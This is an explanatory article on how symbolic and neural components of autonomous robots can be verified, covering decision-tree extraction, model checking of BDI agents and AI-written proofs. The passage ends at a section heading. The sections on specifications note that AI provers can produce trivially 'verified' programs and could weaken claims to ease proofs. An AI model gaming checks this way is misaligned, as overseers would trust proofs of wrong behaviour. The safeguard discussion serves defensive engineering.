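# Symbolic and sub-symbolic AI components: how the choice of implementation determines which verification techniques apply

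## Symbolic and sub-symbolic components, and what verification means

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, some spacecraft and the robots that work inside nuclear plants, use software to make decisions without human control. Such a system has many components, and engineers can build those that involve artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. A symbolic component uses explicit rules, plans or logical statements. A sub-symbolic (or "connectionist") component uses numerical parameters fitted to data through training. In practice it is a neural network, which consists of simple arithmetic units and behaves according to the weights of the connections between them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, makes much the same distinction. It describes symbolic AI as manipulating symbols "according to explicitly defined rules" and subsymbolic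 AI as relying on "an implicit encoding of information" that can come from experience or raw data.

The distinction matters most to people who have to show that a system is safe. How they build a component strongly affects whether they can prove that it behaves correctly, can only test it, or can at best limit the damage when it goes wrong.

### An inspection robot and its parts

One example is a robot that patrols an industrial plant, photographs equipment, reads gauges, and must stop for people. Such robots are in ordinary commercial use. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a figure from the manufacturer Boston Dynamics of more than 1,500 Spot robots with customers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for nuclear sites, a small wheeled robot that photographs areas containing radioactive material so that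 people don't have to enter them.

The robot can be divided into three parts. Perception turns camera images into a statement about the world, such as "a person stands 1.4 metres ahead". Decision uses that statement to choose between stopping and continuing. Motion control turns the choice into commands for the motors and brakes. Real designs have more parts. The inspection rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) has a vision system for obstacles, an infrared sensor for unusually hot spots, a reasoning program that picks the next place to visit, a planner that computes routes, another reasoning program that picks the shortest route, a battery monitor, and an interface that passes instructions to the hardware. Information still passes from perception to decision to motion control, and so do errors. If perception misses a person, the robot will keep moving even if the decision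 component works correctly.

The designer has more choice of implementation for some parts than for others. Perception is usually a neural network, because nobody knows how to write down rules that pick out a person from a grid of pixels. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) says more generally that sub-symbolic methods suit problems where people do not understand well how to reach the decision, or cannot easily describe it in logic. Motion control is often a feedback controller, a formula that compares the robot's actual speed with the intended one and corrects the difference, and engineers have well-established checks for such controllers. The decision part could be symbolic or sub-symbolic, and developers have started to use large AI models for it too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* mentions a Google demonstration in which the model Gemini 4 Argon controls a real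 Spot.

### The same decision as a rule and as a network

Written symbolically, the stopping decision can be a single rule:

> If the nearest detected person is less than 2 metres away, stop. Otherwise, continue.

A reader can check much of this rule without running it. The condition compares distance with a single threshold. It ignores speed and covers every distance under 2 metres, and anyone who thinks 2 metres is too short can dispute that number directly. In a program with two hundred such rules, the reader would also have to check that no other rule overrides this one. That is harder, so symbolic programs need checking tools too.

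Now let a small neural network make the decision. It takes the distance $d$ to the nearest person, in metres, and the robot's speed $v$, in metres per second, which never exceeds 1.5. Two hidden units each compute a weighted sum and replace any negative result with zero. A final unit combines them into a score $s$, and the robot stops whenever the score is above zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2.9 - 1.2d + 0.3v)$$

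$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.2 - 0.9d + 0.8v)$$

$$s = h_1 - 2.5\,h_2 - 0.4$$

The weights are illustrative, but training produces networks of this kind, usually with thousands or millions of numbers instead of nine. None of the nine corresponds to the 2 metres in the rule. A reader can instead try cases. With a person 1.5 metres away and the robot moving at 1 metre per second, the score is 1.0 and the robot stops. With the person 3 metres away, the score is −0.4 and it continues. Both answers are right. But with a person 0.3 metres away and the robot at full speed, $h_1$ is 2.99, $h_2$ is 1.13 and the score is about −0.24, so the robot drives into the person.

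Algebra shows how far the fault extends. At any distance under 2 metres, $h_1$ is above zero, which leaves two cases. When $h_2$ is zero, the score is $2.5 - 1.2d + 0.3v$, which is positive at every distance under 2 metres. When $h_2$ is above zero, the score is $2.0 + 1.05d - 1.7v$, which at full speed is negative for anyone nearer than about half a metre. Less than 3 percent of the combinations of distance and speed at which the robot should stop give a negative score, so twenty trials chosen at random from all those at which it should stop would probably miss the fault.

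A small enough network can be analysed by hand. A few lines of school algebra revealed this one's fault and covered every possible input. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so the method quickly becomes impractical.

### Learned does not mean sub-symbolic

The terms "symbolic" and "sub-symbolic" are more useful if they describe the form of the finished component, whatever its origin. Luckcuck comes close to equating "sub-symbolic" with "learned" by listing machine learning and neural networks together under that heading. But a program can also learn a decision tree from data, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. ISO/IEC lists decision trees alongside neural networks as examples of machine learning algorithms. A learned tree for the robot might be: if the person is closer than 2.1 metres, stop; if not, but the robot is moving faster than 1.2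 metres per second and the person is closer than 2.8 metres, stop; otherwise continue. The thresholds are odd because a program chose them, but a reader can check them just as easily as the handwritten 2 metres.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes how to replace a trained neural network with a decision tree that is easier to verify. The researchers started from a network that controlled a simple game or machine and recorded which action it chose in many situations. They then trained a tree on the record, giving extra weight to the situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed as well as the networks. For a toy version of the video game Pong, the researchers set out to prove that the tree never loses. Their tool first found a starting position from which it does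 lose, and they removed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. A person cannot take in a tree of several hundred nodes at a glance, so "checkable" here means checkable by a tool. The trees worked from the coordinates of the ball and paddle, not from the pixels on the screen, so the method offers a replacement for the inspection robot's decision part but does not help with its perception.

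The same function can sometimes be implemented exactly as either a neural network or a decision tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm that builds an equivalent tree from any neural network controller that picks the highest-scoring action from a fixed list. Without exact equivalence, a proof about the tree does not carry over to the network. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified trees extracted from networks that coordinate several robots, then tested the original networks for the same properties in random trials. The results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence about the networks, but it comes from testing, so a designer who wants the proof to apply has to use the tree.

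A symbolic form does not make a component correct either. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trained decision trees on a standard exercise, keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart. Some trees earned close to the maximum score, but the researchers could not prove any of these safe for the full 200 steps, and in one case the proof reached only 27. (Their method is conservative, so a failed proof does not establish that the pole would fall.) The tree form did give them a definite answer and identify the problem regions, which they used in further training. On a second exercise, driving a car out of a valley, retraining on those regions produced a provably safe tree in 53 of 60 runs.

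### Verification, validation and specification

Verification means checking whether a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking whether that specification was the right one. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. NASA's software handbook similarly describes verification as ensuring that "you built it right".

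A specification, or property, is a statement of what a component must or must not do, precise enough for a tool to check. For the robot's decision part it could read:

$$\text{for all } d, v:\quad 0 \le d < 2 \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le v \le 1.5 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{output} = \text{stop}$$

The handwritten rule and the learned tree satisfy this property. The small network does not, and verifying it with the algebra above produced a counterexample. Validation would involve checking whether 2 metres is the right distance. If the robot needs 2.3 metres to stop on a wet floor, the rule passes verification but the robot can still hit someone. The property covers only the decision component and takes the reported distance as given. "The robot never touches a person" is a property of the whole machine, so it also depends on the camera and the brakes. Specifying such properties precisely is a large part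 of the work. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* reports 28 formalised requirements for a rover.

Engineers have four main ways to compare a system with its specification. Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen inputs and compares the results with what should have happened. It can use the real robot in a real corridor, but it covers only a sample of the possible cases. Even crude simulations can be useful. Luckcuck reports a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which one could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test.

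Model checking automatically searches every state that a model of the system, or in some tools the program itself, can reach. It either confirms that a property holds in all of them or returns a run that breaks it. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western, Araiza-Illan et al., 2016) contrasts this exhaustive search with simulation, which checks only a sample. However, the search is exhaustive only for the model, which may leave out details such as a wet floor. The number of states can also grow too large for any computer to search.

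Theorem proving derives the property from a mathematical description of the system by logical steps. Software checks the steps and often finds many of them. The technique can handle infinitely many states, such as every possible position and speed, but requires more skill to use. Luckcuck's example is a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps its distance from fixed and moving obstacles. The tool completed 85 percent of the proof steps automatically.

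Runtime verification checks the system while it operates. A separate program, the monitor, compares what the robot does with the specification and, if it detects a violation, can log the event, alert someone or trigger a safe stop. Runtime verification covers only the current run and uses some memory and computing time, but it checks the robot in the real building rather than in a model of it.

### The claim and its wording

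A common piece of advice in this field is to prefer symbolic components because they are easier to verify. Two documents from the summer of 2021 state it clearly. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper by three academic computer scientists and three staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator. It holds that an agent-based approach, built around a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, is "likely to be easier to formally verify" than one based on machine learning. Luckcuck's own position paper from six weeks later describes symbolic AI, such as agent-based systems, as "often easier to verify" and says sub-symbolic AI "can prove more difficult". The reason given is that symbolic systems are explicit and rest on mathematical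 logic.

Both versions are hedged, and they are not independent, since Luckcuck is the first author of both. They also make different comparisons. Luckcuck compares symbolic with sub-symbolic components, whereas the white paper compares agents with machine learning. A learned decision tree is on the favourable side of the first comparison because it is symbolic, but on the unfavourable side of the second because it is learned. The white paper partly acknowledges this, saying that what a machine has learned can sometimes be expressed as clear rules and analysed in the traditional ways, and it prefers machine learning of that kind. Luckcuck's wording is therefore the better one to test.

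Three practices follow from the claim in both documents, and all three assume that some hard-to-analyse components will remain. The first is to limit the number of such components. The inspection robot, for example, would use a neural network to recognise people and a rule to stop. The second is to protect the rest of the system from the hard-to-analyse components, for instance by placing a simpler, checkable component (a "governor") between the network's output and the motors. The third is to continue checks while the system runs, because no analysis made beforehand can foresee everything about the building.

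Five years later, Farrell and colleagues called the choice a compromise in their report on a 2024 workshop, whose participants included the white paper's three academic authors. They wrote that symbolic approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify, but that sub-symbolic ones are "typically more scalable". They added that neuro-symbolic systems, which combine the two, still have reliability problems. Luckcuck's 2021 position paper had listed the labour of writing rules, and the difficulty of expressing some problems as rules, as drawbacks of the symbolic approach. "Scalable" seems to cover both. A neural network scales in the sense that it can handle millions of pixels, but the methods for assuring it may not scale. Farrell and colleagues list scalability as a current challenge for techniques that force a network to respect logical constraints as it learns. A network's capacity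 for large inputs helps little with the robot's stopping decision, which depends on one or two numbers, but the designer has hardly any alternative to a network for processing the millions of numbers from the robot's camera.

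## Choosing how to build each component

A designer has to choose between a symbolic and a sub-symbolic implementation for each function, and ease of verification is only one consideration. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, a white paper that UK nuclear regulators co-wrote, compares this choice with picking a programming language for a safety-critical system. Engineers who write software for a car's brakes may pick a language whose tools can rule out whole classes of error, even if they would finish sooner in another. The white paper likewise treats the ease of verifying a component, understanding it and demonstrating its safety as key factors in how to build it. Luckcuck instead compares the choice with choosing a person to do the same job, and asks how anyone could check that person's decisions and how much confidence the checks would give.

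The comparison with programming languages is limited, because programmers can write almost any program in almost any language. A stricter language only makes their work slower and less convenient, whereas a designer who insists on rules may be unable to build some functions at all, such as recognising people in camera images. The white paper allows for such cases by advising designers to use opaque statistical techniques only where necessary, but it leaves them to work out where that is.

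### A procedure for each function

Luckcuck, the white paper and Dennis, Farrell and Fisher (2023), in *Developing Multi-Agent Systems with Degrees of Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, all give advice on this choice. Put together, it amounts to roughly the following procedure:

1. List the system's functions, with the inputs and outputs of each.
2. For each function, try to write down what correct behaviour is, using only quantities that the component receives or produces.
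3. Work out how severe the consequences would be if this component failed and everything else worked.
4. Find out what evidence the assessor, such as a regulator, will want.
5. Estimate what the rules would cost to write and keep up to date.
6. Choose the most checkable implementation that can do the job. Then count the hard-to-analyse components that remain, and look for ways to remove some.

A property can be clear to any reader and still fail the second step. "Report a person whenever one is present" fails because the component receives only pixels, and nobody can define "a person is present" in terms of pixels, so a tool has nothing to check. The stopping decision passes because its property mentions only distance, speed and the output. Route planning also passes, because anyone can state that a route must be connected, avoid closed corridors and be as short as possible, even without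 knowing how to find one.

The white paper suggests starting with how a human operator currently does the job safely. This works best where people already follow explicit rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes DAISY, a prototype that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients by applying rules that clinicians specified. The same report notes that the nuclear industry uses little AI because developers struggle to show that it is safe for specific operations. A designer in that industry might have to reject the best-performing implementation because no assessor would accept the available safety evidence.

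Dennis and colleagues also consider speed. They describe symbolic agents as transparent and verifiable, but much slower than neural ones and liable to be overwhelmed by data. They argue that a symbolic agent would be too slow to steer a vehicle around an obstacle in an emergency, so the vehicle might carry both kinds of agent and use the symbolic one when it has time to reason. Their argument is plausible for an agent that weighs several plans, but it doesn't justify using a network for the robot's stopping decision, because a computer can compare a distance with a threshold faster than it can run even a small network.

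*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also outlines a more elaborate method, which would score systems and verification techniques on the same ten criteria and pick a technique whose profile fits the system. The criteria include how open the environment is, how strict the regulation is and how quickly a human would have to take over. Some of the workshop's participants scored its case studies from 0 to 5 on each criterion, though they call their scores subjective. All the case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk, so a single risk score for a whole system does little to guide the choice. Severity varies much more between the functions of one robot.

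### The inspection robot, function by function

Suppose the robot has six functions: recognising people, reading gauges, deciding when to stop, choosing the next place to inspect, planning a route and controlling the motors.

The choice is easiest for the stopping decision. Its correct behaviour can be stated in one line, a failure could injure someone, and the rule takes almost no effort to write. Engineers can use a standard feedback controller for motor control and a textbook search algorithm for route planning. The search algorithm comes with a standard proof that it finds the shortest route, but the proof holds only if the map is correct.

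Choosing the next place to inspect takes more thought because it depends on the battery, on which places the robot has already visited and on what the operators have asked for. People can state all of these as conditions, so either a set of rules or a BDI agent would work. A BDI agent is a program that holds explicit beliefs and goals and selects plans whose conditions its current beliefs satisfy. A wrong choice would usually waste a trip, but it would be more serious if the robot ran out of power in a radioactive area and someone had to fetch it.

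That leaves two functions for neural networks, reading gauges and recognising people. A misread gauge could hide a fault in the plant, though a person who looks at the photograph can catch the mistake. The plant could also replace its dials with gauges that transmit their readings, which would remove the need for this network. The network that recognises people is harder to remove, but the designer can reduce what depends on it. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest object of any kind and pass it straight to the stopping rule. The robot would then stop for boxes as well as people, which would slow it down, but it would no longer need a network to stop for a person. It could still use the network to keep further away from people than from boxes.

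The design now has one hard-to-analyse component instead of two, but this count can mislead. A designer could also reduce the count to one by replacing all six functions with a single network that turns camera images into motor commands, as some developers of driverless cars do, but that would leave no other component to verify. The designer should therefore ask which of the robot's actions depend on each hard-to-analyse component.

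### Strong methods for the most critical parts

The severity of a failure should also determine how much effort goes into verification. A component's criticality is the level of assurance against failure that it needs, and many industries grade it on a scale, such as the Safety Integrity Levels. The white paper mostly uses the phrase "importance to the system's safety" because "criticality" means something else in a nuclear plant. A mixed-criticality system has components of different criticality on the same hardware, usually to reduce weight, power use or heat.

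The white paper recommends identifying the most critical components and using the strongest methods, such as formal proof, on those. Its example is a component that limits a robot's speed or the force it can apply. The team then does not have to prove everything else correct. On the inspection robot, the stopping rule should be proved correct, but ordinary testing is enough for the program that files the photographs.

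Sharing hardware complicates this. If the photograph program occupies the processor for half a second, a robot moving at its full speed of 1.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres before the stopping rule can run. The robot could then hit someone even though the proof of the rule is correct. The designer therefore has to either show that the less critical program cannot delay the more critical one or give the stopping rule its own processor. The nuclear inspection project in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* goes further and requires a safety system physically separate from the control system.

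A more basic difficulty is that the strongest verification methods may not work on the most critical component. In the robot's original design, recognising people was as critical as stopping for them, but no one could write down what a proof of correct recognition would have to show. Adding the laser scanner moved the critical job to components that engineers know how to check. Teams that assess criticality only after fixing the design lose the chance to make such changes.

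### What applies to what

Every kind of implementation can be tested and monitored at runtime. The table lists the other techniques that apply to each kind and the main limits of those techniques.

| Implementation | Techniques beyond testing and monitoring | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| BDI agent | Model checking of the agent program, over every combination of beliefs it might hold | The number of states can grow too large; the beliefs may be false |
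| Rule base | Logic solvers and theorem provers, which look for conflicts, gaps and forbidden conclusions | Work can double with each added condition; some kinds of rule have no guaranteed automatic answer |
| Lookup table | A check of every entry | Size multiplies with each input; values between entries need separate treatment |
| Decision tree | Solvers that examine every path from the first question to an action | Proofs about a sequence of actions need a model of the physics |
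| Feedback controller | Stability analysis; theorem proving for combined software and motion | The model of the machine may not match the real one |
| Small neural network | Neural network verification against a numerical property | Computing time can rise steeply with size |
| Large neural network | Statistical estimates of error; checks that small changes to an input do not change the output | Usually no written property for the function as a whole |

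A lookup table grows quickly with the number of inputs. For the stopping decision, a table covering distances up to 5 metres and speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, both in steps of 0.1, has about 800 entries, and a program could check them all almost instantly. A third input with 20 possible values would bring the total to 16,000. A camera image has millions of inputs, which is far too many for a lookup table.

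Rule bases are not always easy to check either. If the rules only combine yes-or-no statements, a tool can settle any question about them by trying every combination of true and false, but 20 statements give about a million combinations. Rules about "every corridor" or "some person" generally need first-order logic. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains that no general procedure can settle every question in that logic. Tools still succeed in many individual cases. The survey also gives an example of correct reasoning from a false premise: if all animals are birds, and all dogs are animals, then all dogs are birds. Similarly, a verified rule base that receives the false report "the corridor is empty" will reason correctly and still conclude that the robot may drive down it.

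For feedback controllers, the white paper recommends validating the model of the machine against the real world, confirming that any simplifications in the software are sound, and showing that the controller works despite differences between the model and the machine.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021) divides the work much as the table does. He suggests formally verifying a symbolic agent's decisions, simulating or testing the feedback controllers, and then testing the whole system in practice. He notes that practical tests often give users and regulators more confidence, so an assessor will probably ask for a demonstration even when the designer has a proof.

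### Converting learned behaviour into a decision tree

For some functions, people can write down what correct behaviour is but not rules that achieve it well. This is often true of controlling fast or awkward movement. The designer can then write poor rules, accept a network as it is, or let a network learn the behaviour and convert it into a form that tools can check.

VIPER, a 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues for copying neural networks into decision trees, is an early example. It kept the trees small by giving more weight to serious mistakes. It needed 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, while an older copying method that weighted all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

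Checking the tree was also much faster than checking a network. The researchers took five situations in Pong and calculated how far the inputs could shift before the tree chose a different action. Each calculation took less than 3 seconds. They used Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, to do the same for a network that played from the same inputs. Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have improved since, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

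Converting the network to a tree can reduce performance, at least on harder tasks. In controlling a simulated running animal, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4 percent. That tree had 9,757 nodes, which also makes it very hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always trace which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Some of the size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

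Copying can also introduce new faults. The 31-node tree for the simplified Pong game had played perfectly in trials. In the losing position that the proof attempt found, the ball started near the edge of the screen, and the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, though the researchers could not tell whether it had others. Besides lengthening the paddle, they found that they could repair the tree by adding one question at the top that selected a safer action in that situation. The rerun proof succeeded in under 5 seconds. An engineer can't normally repair a network this locally, because changing a few weights may alter its behaviour in unrelated situations.

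A tree also tends to share any gap in what its teacher learned. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, both the network and the tree got perfect scores, but neither was stable in the sense of settling back to rest after a disturbance. The score only required the pole to stay above a certain height. Getting a stable tree required copying a different controller that had a stability guarantee.

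Finally, some proofs need a model of the world as well as the tree. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their tree always wins at the real Atari Pong, because they had no model of how the ball and paddles move. Their safety proof for the moving cart covered only the first ten time steps and used simplified physics. The inspection robot's property "stop if anyone is within 2 metres" needs no such model because it concerns a single decision, but proving "never touch anyone" would require a model of how the robot and the people around it move.

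### Programs that come with proofs

Since 2025, researchers have made rapid progress on another way to get checkable code from a learned system. A large language model writes an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets a specification. Only the program becomes part of the robot. The model is as opaque as any other large network, but the program is a symbolic component, and a separate tool checks the proof, so relying on the proof doesn't require trusting the model.

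*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and a proof, and compares three systems for checking them. Two, Dafny and Verus, use an automatic solver that fills in much of the proof once the author has added suitable annotations to the program. Verus does this for programs in Rust, a widely used programming language. In the third system, Lean, the author builds a proof in steps and a small core program checks it.

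At first, models were far better at writing code than at proving anything about it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The model wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks, correct specifications for 52.3 percent and correct proofs for only 4.9 percent. *VeriContest* (May 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competition problems in Rust. The strongest model scored 97.51 percent on code, 57.16 percent on specifications and 13.82 percent on proofs. It produced a verified program from an English description for 6.76 percent of the problems.

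Five months later, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, reported that their system EasyProver had proved or disproved the statement about the program in all 189 VERINA tasks. A disproof is also useful, because the designer learns from it that the program and the specification disagree. EasyProver uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training and can split a hard proof among hundreds of sub-agents. Its result is a very large improvement on o3's in little more than a year, although the two are not directly comparable, because EasyProver received finished statements and could use far more computing power.

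For a harder test, the researchers then had a model write Rust programs for competition problems, automatically translated the programs into Lean, and generated statements about the translated code. Proofs about such code must account for details that a mathematician could ignore, such as a sum too big for the computer's fixed-size numbers. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements, or 52.7 percent, with a 30-minute limit for each.

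These programs are still small. Ganguly and colleagues kept only problems that a single function can solve without storing anything between calls, and they excluded some common programming features. The robot's stopping decision would qualify, but a BDI agent would not, because it keeps beliefs and plans from one moment to the next. *AutoSpec* (2026) notes a related gap in earlier benchmarks, which did not systematically test AI agents on real-world programs that a tool had translated into a verification language.

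### How much of the cost of rules remains

These results bear on Luckcuck's two objections to symbolic components, the labour of writing rules and the difficulty of expressing some problems as rules.

Language models have largely removed the first objection for small, well-described functions. A score of 97.51 percent on competition problems suggests that writing the program no longer takes the most work, and proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. The effort of writing rules is now a much weaker reason to use a network for a decision like when to stop, and designers who relied on that reason a few years ago should reconsider it.

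The second objection still applies to functions such as recognising people in images, which have no written property to prove. If a language model wrote a program for that job, the program would probably call a neural network anyway.

Somebody also has to find out what the rules should be. DAISY's rules came from clinicians, and rules for the plant would have to come from the people who run it. Even in 2021, when proofs took much more work, Luckcuck described building specifications as the bottleneck for most formal methods. Now that code and proofs take less, specifications account for a larger share of the work.

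### When the specification is wrong

Cheap proofs make mistakes in the specification more important. A program that always stops satisfies the robot's stopping property, and the robot never leaves its charging station. Now suppose someone writes the condition the wrong way round:

$$\text{output} = \text{stop} \ \Rightarrow\ d < 2$$

A program that never stops satisfies this version. A proof checker would accept both programs. A human programmer probably wouldn't write either, but an AI system that searches for any program with a valid proof might well find them.

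The standard remedy for the first mistake is to require liveness as well as safety. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* distinguishes safety properties, under which something bad never happens, from liveness properties, under which something good eventually does. The designer could add that the robot must continue whenever the nearest person is at least 2 metres away. But together, the two conditions are equivalent to the original rule. The complete specification of such a small function repeats the program, so proving that they match adds little. Proofs are much more useful when the specification is far shorter than the program, as with a route planner, or with two hundred interacting rules that must never let the robot move towards a person.

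Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how little "verified" can mean in practice. They recreated an earlier method that generates programs by way of Dafny, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 standard tasks, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. However, 94.7 percent of the accepted programs contained no postcondition, which is the statement of what must be true of the result. For these, Dafny had checked such things as whether the program finishes, but not whether it gives the right answer. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification. (That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.)

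The researchers' own system requires the reference. Even so, 11.48 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 14.82 percent on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though a test failure does not prove it. The researchers give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires the answer not to be negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, which is wrong but meets the specification, so the proof is valid.

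Designers can guard against this by checking whether the specification rejects examples of wrong behaviour, a test that Vempaty and colleagues credit to *VeriContest*. For the robot, one example would be the output "continue" when a person is 1 metre away, and another would be the output "stop" in an empty corridor. The original property rejects the first but accepts the second, which reveals the missing condition. Preventing the prover from changing the specification also helps. Ganguly and colleagues had one AI agent write each statement, then froze the statement before another agent tried to prove it, so the second agent could not make the proof easier by weakening the claim.

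Neither precaution would reveal that 2 metres is too short on a wet floor. Someone has to measure that.

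## Verifying a symbolic decision-making agent

Unlike the stopping rule, the inspection robot's choice of where to inspect next depends on what has already happened. The program must store information about earlier events, so a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of them. BDI agents suit such jobs, and they are also the main example used to support the claim that symbolic systems are easier to verify.

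### How a BDI agent runs

BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Bratman, who viewed humans as planning agents. Rao and Georgeff turned it into a formal logic, and a family of programming languages followed. In these languages, a belief is a statement that the program currently stores, such as "the battery is low", and it may be false. A desire, or goal, is something the program should try to bring about. An intention is a goal for which the program has already selected a plan.

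The programmer writes the plans in advance. In Gwendolen, a BDI language designed with verification in mind, each plan has three parts:

$$\text{trigger} : \{\text{guard}\} \leftarrow \text{body}$$

The trigger is an event, usually a new goal or a new belief. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and the body is a list of steps, which can be physical actions, changes to beliefs or new goals. One plan for the inspection robot might have the trigger "inspect the next room", the guard "the battery is charged and room 4 is unvisited", and the body "drive to room 4, photograph it, record it as visited".

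Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, describe the cycle that most BDI platforms share. When an event occurs, the agent collects the plans with a matching trigger and keeps those whose guards are currently true. It picks one and executes its body. A new goal in the body is treated as a new event and starts the same cycle. If a step fails, the agent usually tries another plan whose guard holds, and abandons the goal only when none is left.

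### Running the program through every possibility

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for Gwendolen and similar languages. It executes the agent's real code rather than a model of it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013 preprint, published in a journal in 2016) explains that an interpreter written in Java carries out the agent's plans, running on a special version of the software that executes Java programs. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, this version saves the state of the program, follows one possibility, then returns and follows another. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes how it also compares new states with old ones to avoid exploring the same state twice.

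Dennis and colleagues list every perception that could reach the agent and supply it with a random selection from the list, instead of simulating its surroundings. The model checker branches at each random choice and explores all the outcomes. If the list contained only "battery low" and "person nearby", the model checker would try neither, each one alone, and both together. The result holds for any sensor input, provided the list is complete.

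In their larger study, they also assumed that perceptions change only when the agent acts. They treated reasoning as instantaneous to keep the search manageable, so the proofs do not cover new information that arrives while the agent is reasoning.

Properties in AJPF combine operators about time with operators about the agent. The symbol $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". $\mathbf{B}$ means that the agent believes a statement, $\mathbf{I}$ that it intends to make the statement true, and $\mathbf{A}$ that it has just taken a given action. An ordinary safety property says that nothing bad ever happens:

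$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$$

Dennis and colleagues replace it with a property about the agent's beliefs:

$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The second property is that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Checking this requires no model of floors, motors or people. The researchers argue that the crucial thing to establish about a decision-maker is that it never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe.

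### A robot that searches for survivors

Their first example is a robot that searches a grid of squares for a person buried after an earthquake. It can detect the person only from the same square. The robot's goal is to reach the belief that it can leave, and it has these plans for doing so:

- If it is not yet in any square, go to an unchecked one.
- If there is no person in the current square and another square is unchecked, record the current one as empty and go to the other.
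- If there is no person in the current square and no other is unchecked, record the current one as empty.
- If there is a person in the current square, record the person as found.
- If the whole area is empty, record that it can leave.

Another plan responds to "found" by sending the location to a second robot, which lifts rubble. Under a separate rule, the agent believes the area is empty when it believes every square on its map is empty.

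The researchers first checked that the robot has a good reason for leaving. If it believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty:

$$\Box\,(\mathbf{B}\,\text{can leave} \Rightarrow (\mathbf{B}\,\text{found} \lor \mathbf{B}\,\text{area empty}))$$

The only perception they had to vary was whether the robot sees a person, and AJPF proved the property automatically.

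They then added a liveness property: if the robot never believes that it sees a person, then for every square it will eventually believe that it has been there. AJPF's property language cannot express "every square", so the researchers wrote nine clauses, one for each square of a 3-by-3 grid. AJPF proved this too, but only for a grid of that size. A larger grid would need a new run, with more clauses and more states.

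### From believing to finding

Neither proof establishes that the robot will find anyone. For that, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions about the world:

1. The robot believes that it sees a person if and only if it is in the same square as the person.
2. The robot believes that it is in a square if and only if it is really there.
3. The person stays in one square.

Suppose the person is in the top left square. If the robot ever believes it sees someone, they are in the same square by the first assumption, and the search has succeeded. If it never does, the progress property implies that it will eventually believe it is in the top left square. It really is there by the second assumption, so it believes it sees the person by the first. This is a contradiction, so the robot must find the person. An automatic logic prover confirmed the argument for the 3-by-3 grid.

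Each assumption is necessary. Without the third, the person could crawl into a square the robot has already checked, and the proof would fail. People in an industrial plant walk around, so this argument could not show that an inspection robot will find everyone in the building.

The second assumption is false for part of every journey. In the plan for moving to another square, the program records the new position before it issues the command to move, so the robot's belief about its position is wrong while it is travelling or if its wheels are stuck. Using a position sensor to set this belief would help, but it would also give the model checker another perception to vary. The mismatch is easy to spot because the plan is four lines long and the assumption is written down. Dennis and colleagues list making assumptions easy to spot as an aim of their method. In a detailed simulation of the robot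 and its surroundings, the same assumption could be in code that few users would see.

### The satellite study

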